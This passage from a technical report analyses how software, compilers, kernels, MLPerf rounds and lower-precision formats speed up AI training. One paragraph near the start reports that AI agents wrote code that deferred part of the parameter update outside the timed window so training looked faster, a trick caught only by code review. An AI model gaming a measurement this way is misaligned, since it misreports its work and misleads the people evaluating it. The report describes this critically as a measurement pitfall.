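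*Chronicals* (Nair, 2026) reports an extreme measurement error. Unsloth, a popular package for fine-tuning models, appeared to process 46,000 tokens per second in one configuration, but the gradients were exactly zero, so the model was learning nothing. With working gradients, the speed was 11,736 tokens per second. Anyone who didn't check the gradients would have mistaken the bug for a 3.9-fold speedup. Nair develops a competing package, but the gradient check is easy to repeat.

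AI agents find subtler tricks. Some of the code that Tian and colleagues excluded postponed part of the parameter update to the next step, so the last postponed part fell outside the timed window and training looked faster than it was. The automated checks missed this, but a review of the source code caught it.

### MegaScale's ablation

An ablation adds or removes components one at a time to measure how much each contributes. The best-known one for a large training system is in *MegaScale* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2024). The team trained a 175-billion-parameter model on 256 GPUs at ByteDance, starting from Megatron-LM and adding eight groups of changes in sequence. The gains below come from dividing the MFU after each addition by the MFU before it.

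| Change added | MFU | Gain over previous row | What it changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM baseline | 47.7% | – | – |
| Parallel transformer block | 52.3% | 9.6% | Model |
| Sliding-window attention | 53.3% | 1.9% | Model |
| Overlap of tensor-parallel communication | 55.5% | 4.1% | Software |
| Overlap of pipeline communication | 58.0% | 4.5% | Software |
| Overlap of data-parallel communication | 59.5% | 2.6% | Software |
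| Efficient operators | 61.2% | 2.9% | Software |
| Data loading and other fixes | 62.3% | 1.8% | Software |
| LAMB optimizer with three times the batch | 65.3% | 4.8% | Optimizer and batch size |

The "efficient operators", which are the kernel work in the narrow sense, consist of FlashAttention-2 and fused kernels for normalization and the activation function. Together they added 1.7 percentage points of MFU, or 2.9% more throughput. This gain is much smaller than the 5.7-fold speedup of attention that FlashAttention's developers measured on GPT-2 medium, because attention accounts for only about 3% of the operations in a model of this size with 2,048 tokens per sequence, and the baseline's large matrix multiplications were already fast.

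The whole sequence made training 1.37 times as fast, but three of the steps changed the model or how it was trained. The parallel transformer block computes attention and the rest of each layer from the same input, so the two can run side by side. Sliding-window attention limits each token to a fixed number of earlier ones. The LAMB optimizer allows larger batches, and Jiang and colleagues used it to increase the batch from 256 to 768 sequences. The five software steps alone raised MFU from 53.3% to 62.3%, a gain of 17%. Even this gain might not apply to the original model, because one of them, the overlap of tensor-parallel communication, was designed around the parallel block.

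To check that these changes did no harm, the engineers trained models with 13 billion parameters. With the two changes to the model, the loss was similar to the baseline's over more than 100 billion tokens. LAMB with four times the batch size matched the usual optimizer's loss after about 250 billion tokens. They did not repeat the comparison at 175 billion parameters, which would have taken far more compute.

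Megatron-LM was a fairly strong baseline. It already split the model in three ways and used an interleaved pipeline schedule, and both systems used ByteDance's network tuning. With the larger batch of 768, Megatron-LM reached 53.0% MFU. MegaScale was therefore 1.23 times as fast by MFU at equal batch size, and the 1.37 figure includes a gain from the larger batch that Megatron-LM could also have had.

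### Why the order matters

The gain credited to a change depends on which other changes are already in place, even when the changes don't interact. Suppose two unrelated changes each save 20 seconds of a step that originally takes 100 seconds. The first one applied speeds up training by a factor of 100/80 = 1.25, and the second by a factor of 80/60 = 1.33.

Changes can also remove some of the same waste. The MegaScale measurements provide an example, with the larger batch as one change and everything else as the other:

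| MFU | Batch of 256 | Batch of 768 |
|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM | 47.7% | 53.0% |
| With MegaScale's other changes | 62.3% | 65.3% |

The larger batch raises throughput by 11.1% if it is added first but only 4.8% if it is added last. A larger batch spreads the communication at the end of each step over more tokens, and MegaScale's other changes had probably hidden some of that communication already. The published sequence adds the larger batch last, which makes it look less important than if it had been added first.

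One remedy is to average over both orders. Speedups multiply, so the right average is the geometric mean:

- larger batch: √(1.111 × 1.048) ≈ 1.08;
- all other changes: √(1.306 × 1.232) ≈ 1.27.

The two factors multiply to 1.37, the full speedup, so the method divides the whole gain without favouring either change. With more changes, the same calculation averages the logarithm of each one's speedup over every order in which the changes could be added. Game theorists call the result the Shapley value. It requires a measurement for every combination, and eight changes have 2⁸ = 256 combinations, which is too many to run on a large cluster. Measuring each change twice, once added alone to the baseline and once removed from the finished system, takes fewer runs. If the two results differ widely, they should be reported together.

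Averaging also conceals changes that work only in combination. When Tian and colleagues tuned Gemma 4 26B, a mixture-of-experts model from Google, turning off recomputation required 18 GiB more memory than the chips had. Turning on the compiler made the job hang because it conflicted with fused kernels from the Liger library. Disabling those kernels resolved the conflict and freed 14 GiB. Together with new attention kernels, these changes made training 2.75 times as fast. A researcher who tested each setting alone would have seen two of them fail and might have discarded both.

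### Gains from compilers and fused kernels

Most published compiler measurements concern torch.compile, the compiler in the PyTorch framework. By default, PyTorch runs in eager mode, executing each operation as soon as the program reaches it, which adds some Python overhead every time. The compiler avoids this overhead and also fuses operations. According to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the research institute Ai2, torch.compile can often match hand-written kernels.

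The measured gains vary widely. *L20-Edu-135M* (2026) describes a small language model trained on a single NVIDIA L20, with fused kernels already in use for attention and several other operations before the compiler was applied. Makin and Maliakkal collected their figures from earlier work, so those figures are the least direct in the table.

| Change | Model and chips | Throughput gain | Source |
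|---|---|---|---|
| torch.compile on top of fused kernels | 135 million parameters, one L20 | 4.6% | *L20-Edu-135M* |
| torch.compile | Dense models, H100 and H200 | 5–10%, but 40% in one H200 setup | Tian and colleagues |
| torch.compile | Dense models, H20 | 20–29%, but 5% with tensor parallelism | Tian and colleagues |
| torch.compile | Gemma 4 26B, 8 H200 | 55% | Tian and colleagues |
| XLA | Various models | 10–30% | Makin and Maliakkal |
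| Fused kernels | 124 million and 760 million parameters, one A100 | 15% and 18% | *Universal Test-Time Training* |
| FlashAttention-2 and fused operators | 175 billion parameters, 256 GPUs | 2.9% | Jiang and colleagues |

For an ordinary dense model on recent chips, it is reasonable to expect a gain of 5–30%, with the lower end more likely if engineers have already fused the main operations. Unusual designs gain more because standard libraries have no fast kernels for them. The differences between chips are harder to explain. Tian and colleagues attribute the large gain on the H20 to the time spent launching kernels. But the H20 has far less computing power than the H100, so its kernels run longer, which should make launches easier to hide.

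Compilation can also slow a program down. *KernelBench* (2025), a benchmark for AI-written kernels, found that torch.compile was sometimes slower than eager mode on small single operations, because the compiled code has a fixed overhead each time it runs. This overhead is separate from compilation time, which the benchmark leaves out.

Sometimes an optimization saves memory rather than time. *torchtune* (2026), a paper on PyTorch's library for fine-tuning, added optimizations one after another on eight H100s. For the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen3, throughput was 466 tokens per second per chip before any optimizations and 433 by the time the compiler was added. Memory use fell from 68 to 44 GB per chip. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 did not fit in memory at first but trained at 129 tokens per second per chip by the end. Its speedup can't be calculated as a ratio because it has no baseline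 speed.

### How a weak baseline inflates the result

A headline speedup is the product of two factors: how much faster a well-tuned existing system is than the chosen baseline, and how much faster the new system is than the well-tuned one. If an untuned baseline processes 100 tokens per second, a well-tuned existing system 200 and a new system 220, the developers can truthfully report a 2.2x speedup, but a team already using the well-tuned system would gain only 10%.

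The baseline's MFU is a useful check on a reported speedup. Gemma 4 26B's 2.75-fold speedup was large mainly because its MFU was only 6.4% before InfraRSI began. The speedup raised MFU to 17.6%, still well below the 25.1% average across NVIDIA's internal jobs, although mixture-of-experts models are harder to run efficiently.

The measured gain also depends on the age of the baseline. Jin and colleagues report that their system trained a 352-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model 1.65 to 1.88 times as fast as a version of Megatron-LM that was several months old. Their system's MFU was 28–32%, which implies about 15–18% for the baseline. NVIDIA has since reported 37% MFU for DeepSeek-V3 on H100s with Megatron Core, the successor to Megatron-LM. The models and number formats differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the same test against current software would probably show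 a smaller speedup.

It can be hard to trace a total speedup to individual optimizations. Nair's headline result is a 3.51-fold speedup over Unsloth, which Nair attributes to the compounded gains of 1.9 times from FlashAttention, 1.5 from torch.compile, 1.4 from fused kernels, 1.2 from packing short texts together and 1.07 from a fused optimizer. However, these gains multiply to 5.1. Either they overlap when combined, or some were measured against a slower baseline than Unsloth.

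### Optimizations written by AI

InfraRSI is one of the more thoroughly tested of several AI systems that now do this work. A language model proposes new settings and edits to the training code. Statistical models of running time and memory use help the system decide what to try next, and they learn from crashes as well as successes. The system uses Amdahl's law to cap the predicted time savings from each change at the time taken by the part of the step it affects.

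Tian and colleagues tried it on four workloads, measuring MFU against the H100's and H200's dense BF16 peak:

| Model | Chips | MFU before | MFU after | Speedup | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 8 H100 | 25.3% | 43.8% | 1.73× | Fused kernels that free memory, no recomputation, micro-batches of two |
| Gemma 4 26B | 8 H200 | 6.4% | 17.6% | 2.75× | Compiler, no recomputation, new attention kernels |
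| Qwen3.8-27B | 8 H200 | 29.3% | 45.4% | 1.55× | Fused kernels, selective recomputation |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 16 H100 | 8.7% | 13.2% | 1.51× | More communication channels, fused activation kernel, grouped communication of gradient norms |
| Mean | | 17.4% | 30.0% | 1.83× | |

InfraRSI changed the launch settings, the kernels and the communication between chips, but not the model, data, batch or optimizer, so these are software speedups in the strict sense. The geometric mean speedup is 1.83, raised substantially by Gemma. The other three models average 1.59.

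In the same tests, a tool that could change only the settings achieved a mean speedup of 1.23×, and two coding agents that could also edit the source code reached 1.34× and 1.37×. This suggests that access to the code helps, but the systems also searched in different ways, so code access may not account for the whole difference.

The language model was poor at predicting which changes would help. It predicted that the compiler would speed up Gemma by 2%, but the measured gain was 55%. It predicted that more communication channels would slow down Qwen3.5-35B-A3B slightly, but they made it 10.2% faster. Overall, its predictions correlated negatively with the results, with coefficients between −0.06 and −0.49. InfraRSI's gains therefore depended heavily on measuring many candidates. This took little compute at such a small scale, and several of the searches on Qwen3.5-9B used six to seven GPU-hours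 each. Results from at most 16 chips are weak evidence about runs on thousands, where communication and stragglers take more of the time.

*ATTUNE* (2026) reports a comparable gain from an AI agent that adjusts the training configuration. For GLM-4.5, a mixture-of-experts model, the agent raised throughput from 728 tokens per second per chip with the public recipe to 1,119, a speedup of 1.54x. The run-by-run record includes the attempts that didn't help. One split the model into 16 pipeline stages instead of eight and rearranged the experts, and ran 2.8% slower. That result counted as a tie in the evaluation, as did a later gain of 1.6%, which is sensible when the noise may be that large.

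*SLAI T-Rex* reports that a Shenzhen team raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's MFU from 11.67% with the open-source recipe to 34.22%, a factor of 2.93. An AI agent called AuraKernel rewrote some of the slowest kernels. It compiled each version, tested it for correctness, timed it on the chip and kept it only if it was faster. Engineers also rearranged the parallelism and data movement, so only part of the gain is due to the agent.

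*KernelEvolve* (2025) describes an AI system that writes kernels for Meta's various chips, and it reports speedups for individual kernels. In one detailed test, most configurations ran 1.2 to 2.0 times as fast. By Amdahl's law, doubling the speed of a kernel that takes 5% of a training step would raise throughput by less than 3%. Meta's engineers also report that the system shortened development from weeks to hours, which could matter more than any single speedup if it makes many small kernels worth optimizing.

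AlphaEvolve's 1% gain, much smaller than these multiples, came from one kernel in a system that Google's experts had already tuned by hand. The other systems could change much more of the software, and most started from public recipes or low utilization. A frontier developer should therefore expect a gain closer to Google's from any one kernel, though many such gains can add up.

Some reported successes are not purely software speedups. *AlphaEvolve* (2026), Google DeepMind's update on the system's later uses, reports that the payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest models while improving the model's quality. A faster kernel would not normally make a model better, so AlphaEvolve probably changed the model or its training method as well.

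## Measuring how software speeds up the same chips over time

A new release of a chip maker's software contains many optimizations. To measure their combined effect, an engineer times the same training job on the same chips with an old release and a new one, keeping the rest of the setup fixed. This method takes far fewer runs than an ablation and includes every interaction between the changes, but it doesn't show how much each change contributed.

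### A year of releases on the H100

SemiAnalysis published one of the clearest series of this kind in August 2025. It covers GPT-3 175B training on 128 H100s, using versions of NVIDIA's NeMo-Megatron training software from January to December 2024. Each training step processed 256 sequences of 2,048 tokens.

| | January 2024 | December 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 MFU | 34% | 54% | 57% more throughput |
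| FP8 MFU | 29.5% | 39.5% | 34% more throughput |
| FP8 cost per million tokens | $0.72 | $0.542 | 25% lower |
| FP8 cost of 300 billion tokens | $218,000 | $162,000 | 26% lower |

The costs assume a constant $1.42 per chip-hour, so they fall only because each chip processes more tokens. We can also use them to check the MFU. At $0.542 per million tokens, a chip processes about 728 tokens per second. With 1.08 trillion FLOP per token, that is 786 TFLOP/s, or 39.7% of the H100's FP8 peak. The FP8 percentages are therefore relative to the FP8 peak, and FP8 was faster than BF16 despite its lower MFU.

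SemiAnalysis attributes the gains to better fused kernels for matrix multiplication and to communication routines that occupy fewer of the chip's processors, among other changes. It does not report how much each change contributed.

Part of the FP8 gain was probably the public software catching up with what NVIDIA's own engineers could already do. NVIDIA regularly enters MLPerf Training, an industry benchmark that compares how long companies' systems take to train a given model. In June 2024 it reported 904 TFLOP/s per chip for GPT-3 175B on 512 H100s, 27% more than a year earlier. That is 46% of the FP8 peak, which implies about 36% in June 2023. The public software reached 29.5% in January 2024, and by December it had passed NVIDIA's 2023 level but not its 2024 level. The size of the lag is uncertain because batch sizes and counting rules may differ between the two series. Still, a developer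 with its own kernel engineers could have had some of these gains earlier and would then have gained less from the 2024 releases.

### Three frameworks on the GB300

In 2026 NVIDIA published software speedups for DeepSeek-V3 on 256 GB300 chips: 1.5 times with its own Megatron Core, about 6 times with PyTorch's TorchTitan, and nearly 10 times with Google's JAX. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Blackwell GB300 Sets New AI Training Records* gives the starting values, which explain most of the difference. JAX started at 418 tokens per second per chip, or about 105 TFLOP/s at the 251 billion FLOP per token that its final results imply.

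| Framework | Start (TFLOP/s per chip) | End (TFLOP/s per chip) | Gain | End compared with Megatron Core's start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron Core | 1,088 (November 2025) | 1,648 | 1.5× | 1.51× |
| TorchTitan | 199 (undated) | 1,197 | 6.0× | 1.10× |
| JAX | About 105 (January 2026) | 1,025 | 9.8× | 0.94× |

JAX improved the most, becoming nearly ten times as fast, but it still finished slowest, 6% slower than Megatron Core had been in November 2025. A team committed to JAX could benefit from that full speedup, but a team already using Megatron Core would have gained nothing by switching to JAX. The JAX and TorchTitan multiples mostly reflect how much tuning for this model and chip each still lacked at the start. Megatron Core's 1.5x gain is the best of the three for estimating how much the fastest available software improved.

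TorchTitan's baseline was low, but perhaps not artificially so. In a joint test by PyTorch and the cloud company Nebius, TorchTitan trained DeepSeek-V3 on 256 B200s at 651 tokens per second per chip in BF16. At about 250 billion FLOP per token, that is roughly 160 TFLOP/s per chip, below NVIDIA's 199. Most of the software gain came from DeepEP, a faster library for communication between chips, which raised throughput by 32% by itself. Adding an 8-bit format for the experts' matrix multiplications brought the total gain to 41%.

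NVIDIA gives a partial breakdown for Megatron Core, whose speed rose from 1,298 to 1,648 TFLOP/s in the three months to June 2026. The gains in full training speed on DeepSeek-V3 were:

- more than 8% from recording the entire training step as one CUDA graph and fusing more kernels;
- 5% from faster kernels for routing tokens to experts;
- 8% from hiding more of the experts' communication behind computation;
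- 4% from dividing the layers more evenly among the pipeline stages.

The listed gains multiply to 1.27, which matches the total. On a logarithmic scale, kernels and launches account for about half and communication and scheduling for the rest. These contributions can't be fully separated, because the better overlap worked only once the CUDA graph had removed CPU delays. NVIDIA's engineers also moved the inputs of attention from 16 to 8 bits but gave no separate figure for DeepSeek-V3, so the listed gains must overlap somewhat or come from different baselines. This change of number format also means that the 1.27 is not purely a kernel and compiler gain.

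Differences in software age can also distort comparisons between chips. NVIDIA compares the GB300's 1,648 TFLOP/s with 606 on the older GB200 and describes the difference as roughly threefold in one generation. But the GB200 figure came from early software. By March 2026, *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* reported 1,048 TFLOP/s on the GB200, 1.7 times the earlier figure. The GB300 is only 1.6 times as fast as that. The June 2026 MLPerf results, which Wccftech's *NVIDIA Blackwell Sweeps Every MLPerf 6.0 Benchmark With No Competition In Sight* (2026) lists by chip, show a similar difference. With 256 chips, GB300s trained DeepSeek-V3 in 33.4 minutes and GB200s in 49.4, making the GB300s 1.48 times as fast. With 512 chips, they were 1.58 times as fast.

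### Successive rounds of MLPerf

MLPerf Training has longer and more public records than most vendors' announcements. MLCommons, a consortium, runs the benchmark, other participants review each submission, and the code is open. According to MLCommons' *MLPerf Training*, the result is the elapsed time a system takes to train a model to a set quality target. In the closed division, everyone must use the same model as the reference version.

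Time to a quality target has an advantage over tokens per second: a faster kernel or coarser number format that damages learning does not get a better result unless its speed makes up for the extra training. But it also mixes two quantities. If a system needs *D* tokens to reach the target and processes *R* tokens per second, the time is *D*/*R*, so the improvement from one round to the next is

*T*₁/*T*₂ = (*R*₂/*R*₁) × (*D*₁/*D*₂).

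Only the first factor is a software speedup. The second depends on settings such as the batch size and learning rate, and its effect can be large. In MLCommons' *Supplemental Results Discussion for MLPerf Training v6.0* (2026), the computer maker HPE describes training Llama 3.1 405B on a single rack of GB300s. The run took 475 minutes at first. Shortening the learning-rate warmup reduced that to 158 minutes, and a smaller batch reduced it to 50, which made training 9.5 times as fast on the same rack.

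HPE's results were in the open division, which has looser rules. The closed division limits such changes but does not forbid them. *Technical Dive into AMD MLPerf Training v5.1 Submission* (Arunachalam, Hodak and colleagues, 2025) explains that submitters for Llama 3.1 8B can choose the batch size, learning rate and length of the learning-rate warm-up, provided the model learns at a rate consistent with reference runs. MLCommons also adjusts results that reach the target with less training than the reference. Most of a closed-division gain should therefore come from higher throughput, though an outsider would need the logs to separate that from the effect of needing less training.

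Several companies have submitted the same model on the same type of chip in more than one round. Salvator's *Peak Training* reports a gain on NVIDIA's Hopper chips, which include the H100, and NVIDIA reports one on Blackwell. Lambda, a cloud company, gives its times on the same rack of 72 GB300s in *MLPerf Training v6.0*. Arunachalam, Hodak and colleagues (2026) report AMD's gains in *Technical Dive into AMD's MLPerf Training v6.0 Submission*. The table includes LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning that freezes the original model and trains small added matrices.

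| Model | Chips | Period | Gain in speed | Number format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 175B | 512 H100 | June 2023 – June 2024 | 27% | FP8 |
| Llama 2 70B LoRA | Hopper, equal numbers | June – November 2024 | 26% | Not stated |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2,496 and 2,560 Blackwell | June – November 2025 | 42% per chip | FP8, then mainly NVFP4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72 GB300 (Lambda) | November 2025 – June 2026 | 23% | Not stated |
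| Llama 3.1 8B | 512 GB300 | November 2025 – June 2026 | 12% | NVFP4 |
| Llama 2 70B LoRA | 512 GB300 | November 2025 – June 2026 | None | NVFP4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 AMD MI355X | November 2025 – June 2026 | About 15% | FP8, then MXFP4 |
| Llama 2 70B LoRA | 8 AMD MI355X | November 2025 – June 2026 | 23% | FP8, then MXFP4 and FP8 |

Some of these figures differ from the published percentages because companies often report time saved. Lambda describes a drop from 14.25 to 11.59 minutes as 18.7% faster, but the system did 23% more work per minute. AMD's 19% for LoRA is also time saved (from 10.18 to 8.27 minutes).

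Lambda's comparison is the cleanest recent one because the hardware was identical and the company attributes the gain purely to software. Blackwell's 42% gain is harder to interpret because an unknown part of it comes from the switch to a 4-bit format. AMD likewise credits both its new format and its kernels. Even when the format stays the same, a gain can include changes unrelated to kernels or compilers. About 4% of the speed in NVIDIA's 2024 GPT-3 submission came from a setting that moved electrical power from the H100's cache to its arithmetic units. While preparing its 2025 entry, AMD cut one validation step from 15 minutes to three by using fewer data-loading processes, a saving that matters much more in a benchmark lasting an hour or two than in a long run that validates rarely.

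Small gains are hard to distinguish from run-to-run variation. MLCommons repeats each benchmark, discards the fastest and slowest results and averages the rest, but language-model times still vary by very roughly 5% in either direction. The ratio of two independent results varies by about 7%. The 12% gain on 512 GB300s is only just outside this range. The five companies that Lambda lists with 72-chip GB300 racks finished Llama 3.1 8B within 2.5% of each other, which is too close to rank them meaningfully.

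The series are also short. MLCommons retires benchmarks as models go out of date, and the GPT-3 175B benchmark lasted only from June 2023 to November 2024. The first GB300 results appeared in November 2025, so no GB300 series in the table is longer than seven months.

### Early gains and plateaus

On the H100, GPT-3 results improved quickly and then flattened. In the six months to mid-2023, NVIDIA's engineers gained up to 17% on single servers, and over the next year they gained 27% on GPT-3. In November 2024 Salvator said GPT-3 performance was 1.3 times its June 2023 level. Allowing for rounding, the additional gain after June 2024 was at most about 6%.

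SemiAnalysis found a similar flattening in Llama 3 8B, which trained only slightly faster in April 2025 than in November 2024. By then, the H100 had been in mass deployment for 23 months. This is suggestive, but five months is a short period, and a model this small doesn't need tensor or pipeline parallelism, so its training speed would barely reflect improvements to the communication that larger models depend on.

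Software gains on the same chip must eventually slow. GPT-3's BF16 MFU was already 54% in December 2024. Pedersen and colleagues measured a ceiling of 74% on an H100, so MFU could rise by at most another 37%. Extending the 57% gain of 2024 for another year would have given an MFU of 85%, which is above that ceiling.

However, the plateau is specific to a combination of chip and workload, and a new workload can bring new software gains. While GPT-3 was levelling off in late 2024, performance on the Llama 2 LoRA benchmark, which MLCommons had introduced that June, rose 26% on Hopper chips. If the later submission used H200s, some of this gain came from hardware, because NVIDIA had already measured a 14% advantage for the H200 over the H100 on that test. NVIDIA also increased the training speed of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, by up to 80% between two benchmark rounds at the same scale.

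AMD's first MLPerf submission for the image model FLUX.1 shows how much optimization can be missing at the start. Arunachalam and colleagues report that replacing the default normalization kernels raised throughput by 28%, and that tuning the new kernels further added 3%. CUDA graphs added 5.3%, the compiler 4.1% and faster format conversion 0.5%. If these gains compound, the total is 45%, mostly from normalization, which does little arithmetic. The 28% gain can't be repeated once good normalization kernels exist.

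Training speed for DeepSeek-V3 on the GB300 had not plateaued by June 2026. With Megatron Core, it rose by 19% from November to March and by another 27% in the following three months. The H100's record with GPT-3 suggests that this pace will not last for a fixed model, but it is a poor guide to when gains will slow, because mixture-of-experts models have more communication and more small operations to optimize.

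### From a benchmark to a months-long run

Most of this evidence comes from companies that sell the chips or rent them out. SemiAnalysis is independent, but its H100 measurements used NVIDIA's scripts on NVIDIA's own cluster. Vendors' engineers know the benchmark models in advance and can write kernels for their exact dimensions. The resulting gains vary greatly, even between two mixture-of-experts models. CUDA graphs and the accompanying fusions sped up DeepSeek-V3 by about 8% and the much smaller GPT-OSS-20B by 93%. A developer with an unpublished design could gain more or less than either. Teams that use plain PyTorch may also have to wait for features that appear first in NVIDIA's own software. SemiAnalysis urged NVIDIA to limit that delay to a month.

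Cluster size also affects MFU. SemiAnalysis reports about 54% BF16 MFU for Llama 3 405B on 576 to 2,304 H100s, while Meta reached 41% on up to 16,384. This 1.3-fold difference can't all be attributed to better software, because each chip in Meta's larger cluster had less work per batch. FP8 runs can be more sensitive to scale because they have less computation time to hide communication behind. With Llama 3 70B, going from 64 to 2,048 H100s reduced MFU from 38.1% to 35.5% in FP8 but only from 54.5% to 53.7% in BF16.

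The short job is an additional problem for MLPerf's largest entries. DeepSeek-V3 took 33.4 minutes on 256 GB300s and 2.02 minutes on 8,192, so 32 times as many chips were only 16.5 times as fast. This probably also helps explain why Llama 3.1 8B gained 23% on 72 GB300s and only 12% on 512. The LoRA benchmark, which showed no gain, takes 24 seconds on 512 chips. Scaling was better in NVIDIA's own comparison of DeepSeek-V3 on 256 and 1,024 chips, where Megatron Core kept 98.5% of its speed per chip, but 1,024 chips is still far fewer than a frontier cluster has.

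Absolute benchmark speeds transfer even less well than the gains. Megatron Core's record is 6,338 tokens per second per chip. That is about 1,410 TFLOP/s per chip under the rule Reflection used for Beam, which counts six operations per active parameter per token. Beam's pretraining on 6,144 GB300 chips reached about 470 TFLOP/s per chip in steady state. The models, chip power limits and possibly the number formats differ, so software explains only part of the gap. Assuming the benchmark speed for Beam would still overestimate its training compute about threefold, even before counting interruptions.

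Benchmark runs also avoid most of the problems of long training runs. AMD's engineers compile all the kernels before timing starts and then reset the model, whereas a production run has to warm up again after every crash. NVIDIA's *Fastest, Largest, Strongest* acknowledges that runs lasting weeks or months depend on resilience as well as speed. A run that starts in March and keeps the same software until June also gets none of the improvements released in between.

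If failures occur at a steady rate per hour, a run with faster software finishes sooner and has proportionally fewer failures, so the whole run speeds up by as much as the benchmark. But new software can be less stable. In August 2025, SemiAnalysis reported that nobody had yet completed a large training run on the GB200, because its software and reliability were still immature. If a new release made training steps 27% faster but reduced goodput from 92.3% to 77% (the better and worse of Beam's two figures), the whole run would be only 6% faster.

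## Estimating the gain from lower numerical precision

Unlike a correctly written faster kernel, a smaller number format can make the trained model worse. An estimate of its gain therefore needs to include both how much faster the chips process tokens and how much extra training would make up for any lost quality.

### Why halving the bits does not double the speed

Peak throughput roughly doubles each time the number format's bit width halves, because circuits that multiply shorter numbers are smaller and move fewer bits. NVIDIA's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) reports that peak 4-bit throughput is four times the BF16 peak on the GB200, which fits this pattern, but six times on the GB300.

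Training speeds up much less. NVIDIA's *Using NVFP4 Low-Precision Model Training for Higher Throughput Without Losing Accuracy* reports that Llama 3 8B trained 1.33 times as fast in FP8 as in BF16 on GB200s, and 1.59 times as fast in NVFP4. NVIDIA's *NVFP4 Pretraining with Megatron Bridge* reports a 1.68x speedup for Llama 3.1 8B on a single GB300.

Amdahl's law fits all three results if about half of the BF16 step shrinks by the full ratio of the peaks and the rest takes as long as before. Solving for the share that shrinks, *f*, gives 0.50 for FP8 and 0.49 for both NVFP4 tests. Even an infinitely fast format would only double the training speed if the other half of the step stayed the same.

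Some of that time goes to operations that stay in higher precision. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes training in FP8, with exceptions for the embedding, the output layer, expert selection, normalization and attention. NVIDIA's 4-bit recipe makes similar exceptions and also keeps about 15% of the linear layers in BF16, mostly at the end of the network. If linear layers took up the whole step, keeping that 15% in BF16 would by itself reduce the GB200's fourfold speedup to 1 / (0.15 + 0.85/4) ≈ 2.8.

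Conversion also takes time. A 4-bit number in NVFP4 can only have the magnitudes 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. The chip therefore divides numbers into blocks of 16, finds the largest magnitude in each block, and stores an 8-bit scale that maps it to about 6. Another scale covers the whole matrix, so the chip must read the entire matrix once before it can convert any of it. The backward pass uses the same matrices in a different orientation, which may require a second conversion.

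Better kernels can reduce this overhead. In Hu's tests on an 8-billion-parameter model, NVIDIA's standard NVFP4 software raised throughput from 18,800 tokens per second per chip in BF16 to 27,600, a factor of 1.47. Custom kernels that merged the scaling and conversion with neighbouring operations reached 37,900, or 2.02 times the BF16 speed.

Memory use and communication fall by a smaller proportion than the format's bit width. NVIDIA's recipe keeps the master copy of the weights and the optimizer state in 32 bits, and in the GB300 test peak memory fell by only 6%, from 221.6 to 207.8 GB. DeepSeek's engineers sent tokens to the experts in FP8 but returned the results in BF16.

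### The realized gain from published utilization

If a report gives MFU in two formats on the same chips, the speedup follows directly:

gain = (FP8 MFU × FP8 peak) / (BF16 MFU × BF16 peak).

The H100's FP8 peak is twice its BF16 peak, so the gain is twice the ratio of the two MFUs, and FP8 is faster whenever its MFU is more than half that of BF16. This works only if each MFU uses the peak for its own format and both use the same operation count. Applied to SemiAnalysis' measurements, the formula gives:

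| Model and chips | BF16 MFU | FP8 MFU | Realized FP8 gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 175B, 128 H100, January 2024 | 34% | 29.5% | 1.74× |
| GPT-3 175B, 128 H100, December 2024 | 54% | 39.5% | 1.46× |
| Llama 3 405B, 576 to 2,304 H100 | About 54% | About 43% | About 1.6× |
| Llama 3 70B, 64 H100 | 54.5% | 38.1% | 1.40× |
| Llama 3 70B, 2,048 H100 | 53.7% | 35.5% | 1.32× |

Energy use provides a rough check. With the December 2024 software, GPT-3 took 3.63 joules per token in BF16 and 2.46 in FP8, a ratio of 1.48.

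The gain from FP8 for GPT-3 shrank during 2024 because BF16 software improved faster than FP8 software. A developer who moved from BF16 on the January software to FP8 on the December software would have trained 2.32 times as fast. If we count the format change first, it contributes a factor of 1.74 and the software contributes 1.34. If we count the software first, it contributes 1.59 and the format change contributes 1.46. The geometric averages across the two orders are 1.59 for the format and 1.46 for the software. We can't simply apply an FP8 speedup from one year to the next year's software.

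### Direct comparisons on the same chips

Recent benchmarks often give tokens per second in each format, which avoids having to choose a peak. Most of the figures below come from four editions of NVIDIA's *Performance*, a page of results for its Megatron Bridge training library: November 2025 for DeepSeek-V3, April 2026 for Llama 3 70B, June 2026 for Llama 3.1 405B and August 2026 for Nemotron 3 Super, a mixture-of-experts model. MXFP8 is an 8-bit format with one scale for every 32 numbers. *Dory1.0-4B* (Fishman, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports the speedup for a small NVIDIA model that can run some of its layers repeatedly.

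| Model | Change of format | GB200 | GB300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 and 3.1 8B | BF16 to NVFP4 | 1.59× | 1.68× |
| Dory1.0-4B | BF16 to NVFP4 | About 1.2× (chip not stated) | – |
| DeepSeek-V3 | BF16 to MXFP8 | 1.28× | 1.13× |
| Llama 3.1 405B | FP8 to NVFP4 | 1.38× | 1.35× |
| Llama 3 70B | FP8 to NVFP4 | 1.18× | 1.41× |
| Nemotron 3 Super | MXFP8 to NVFP4 | 1.02× | 1.04× |

Large dense models gain the most from 4-bit precision. Mixture-of-experts models gain very little, probably because communication and small operations take up more of their time. On B200 chips in April 2026, Nemotron 3 Super was 11% slower in NVFP4 than in MXFP8, but the format may not be the cause, because only the 4-bit run split each layer across two chips. Parallelism settings also differ in several rows of the table.

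The estimated gain also depends on the 8-bit baseline. For Llama 3.1 405B, NVFP4 was 1.48 to 1.49 times as fast as MXFP8 but only 1.35 to 1.38 times as fast as plain FP8. The lower range is the better estimate for a developer who would otherwise choose the fastest 8-bit option.

### Converting a rise in loss into compute

Low precision usually leaves the model with a slightly higher loss. A scaling law can convert the difference into extra training. *QuEST* (2025), which introduces a method for training with very few bits, starts from the form that Hoffmann and colleagues proposed in 2022:

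*L* = *A* *N*^(−*α*) + *B* *D*^(−*β*) + *E*.

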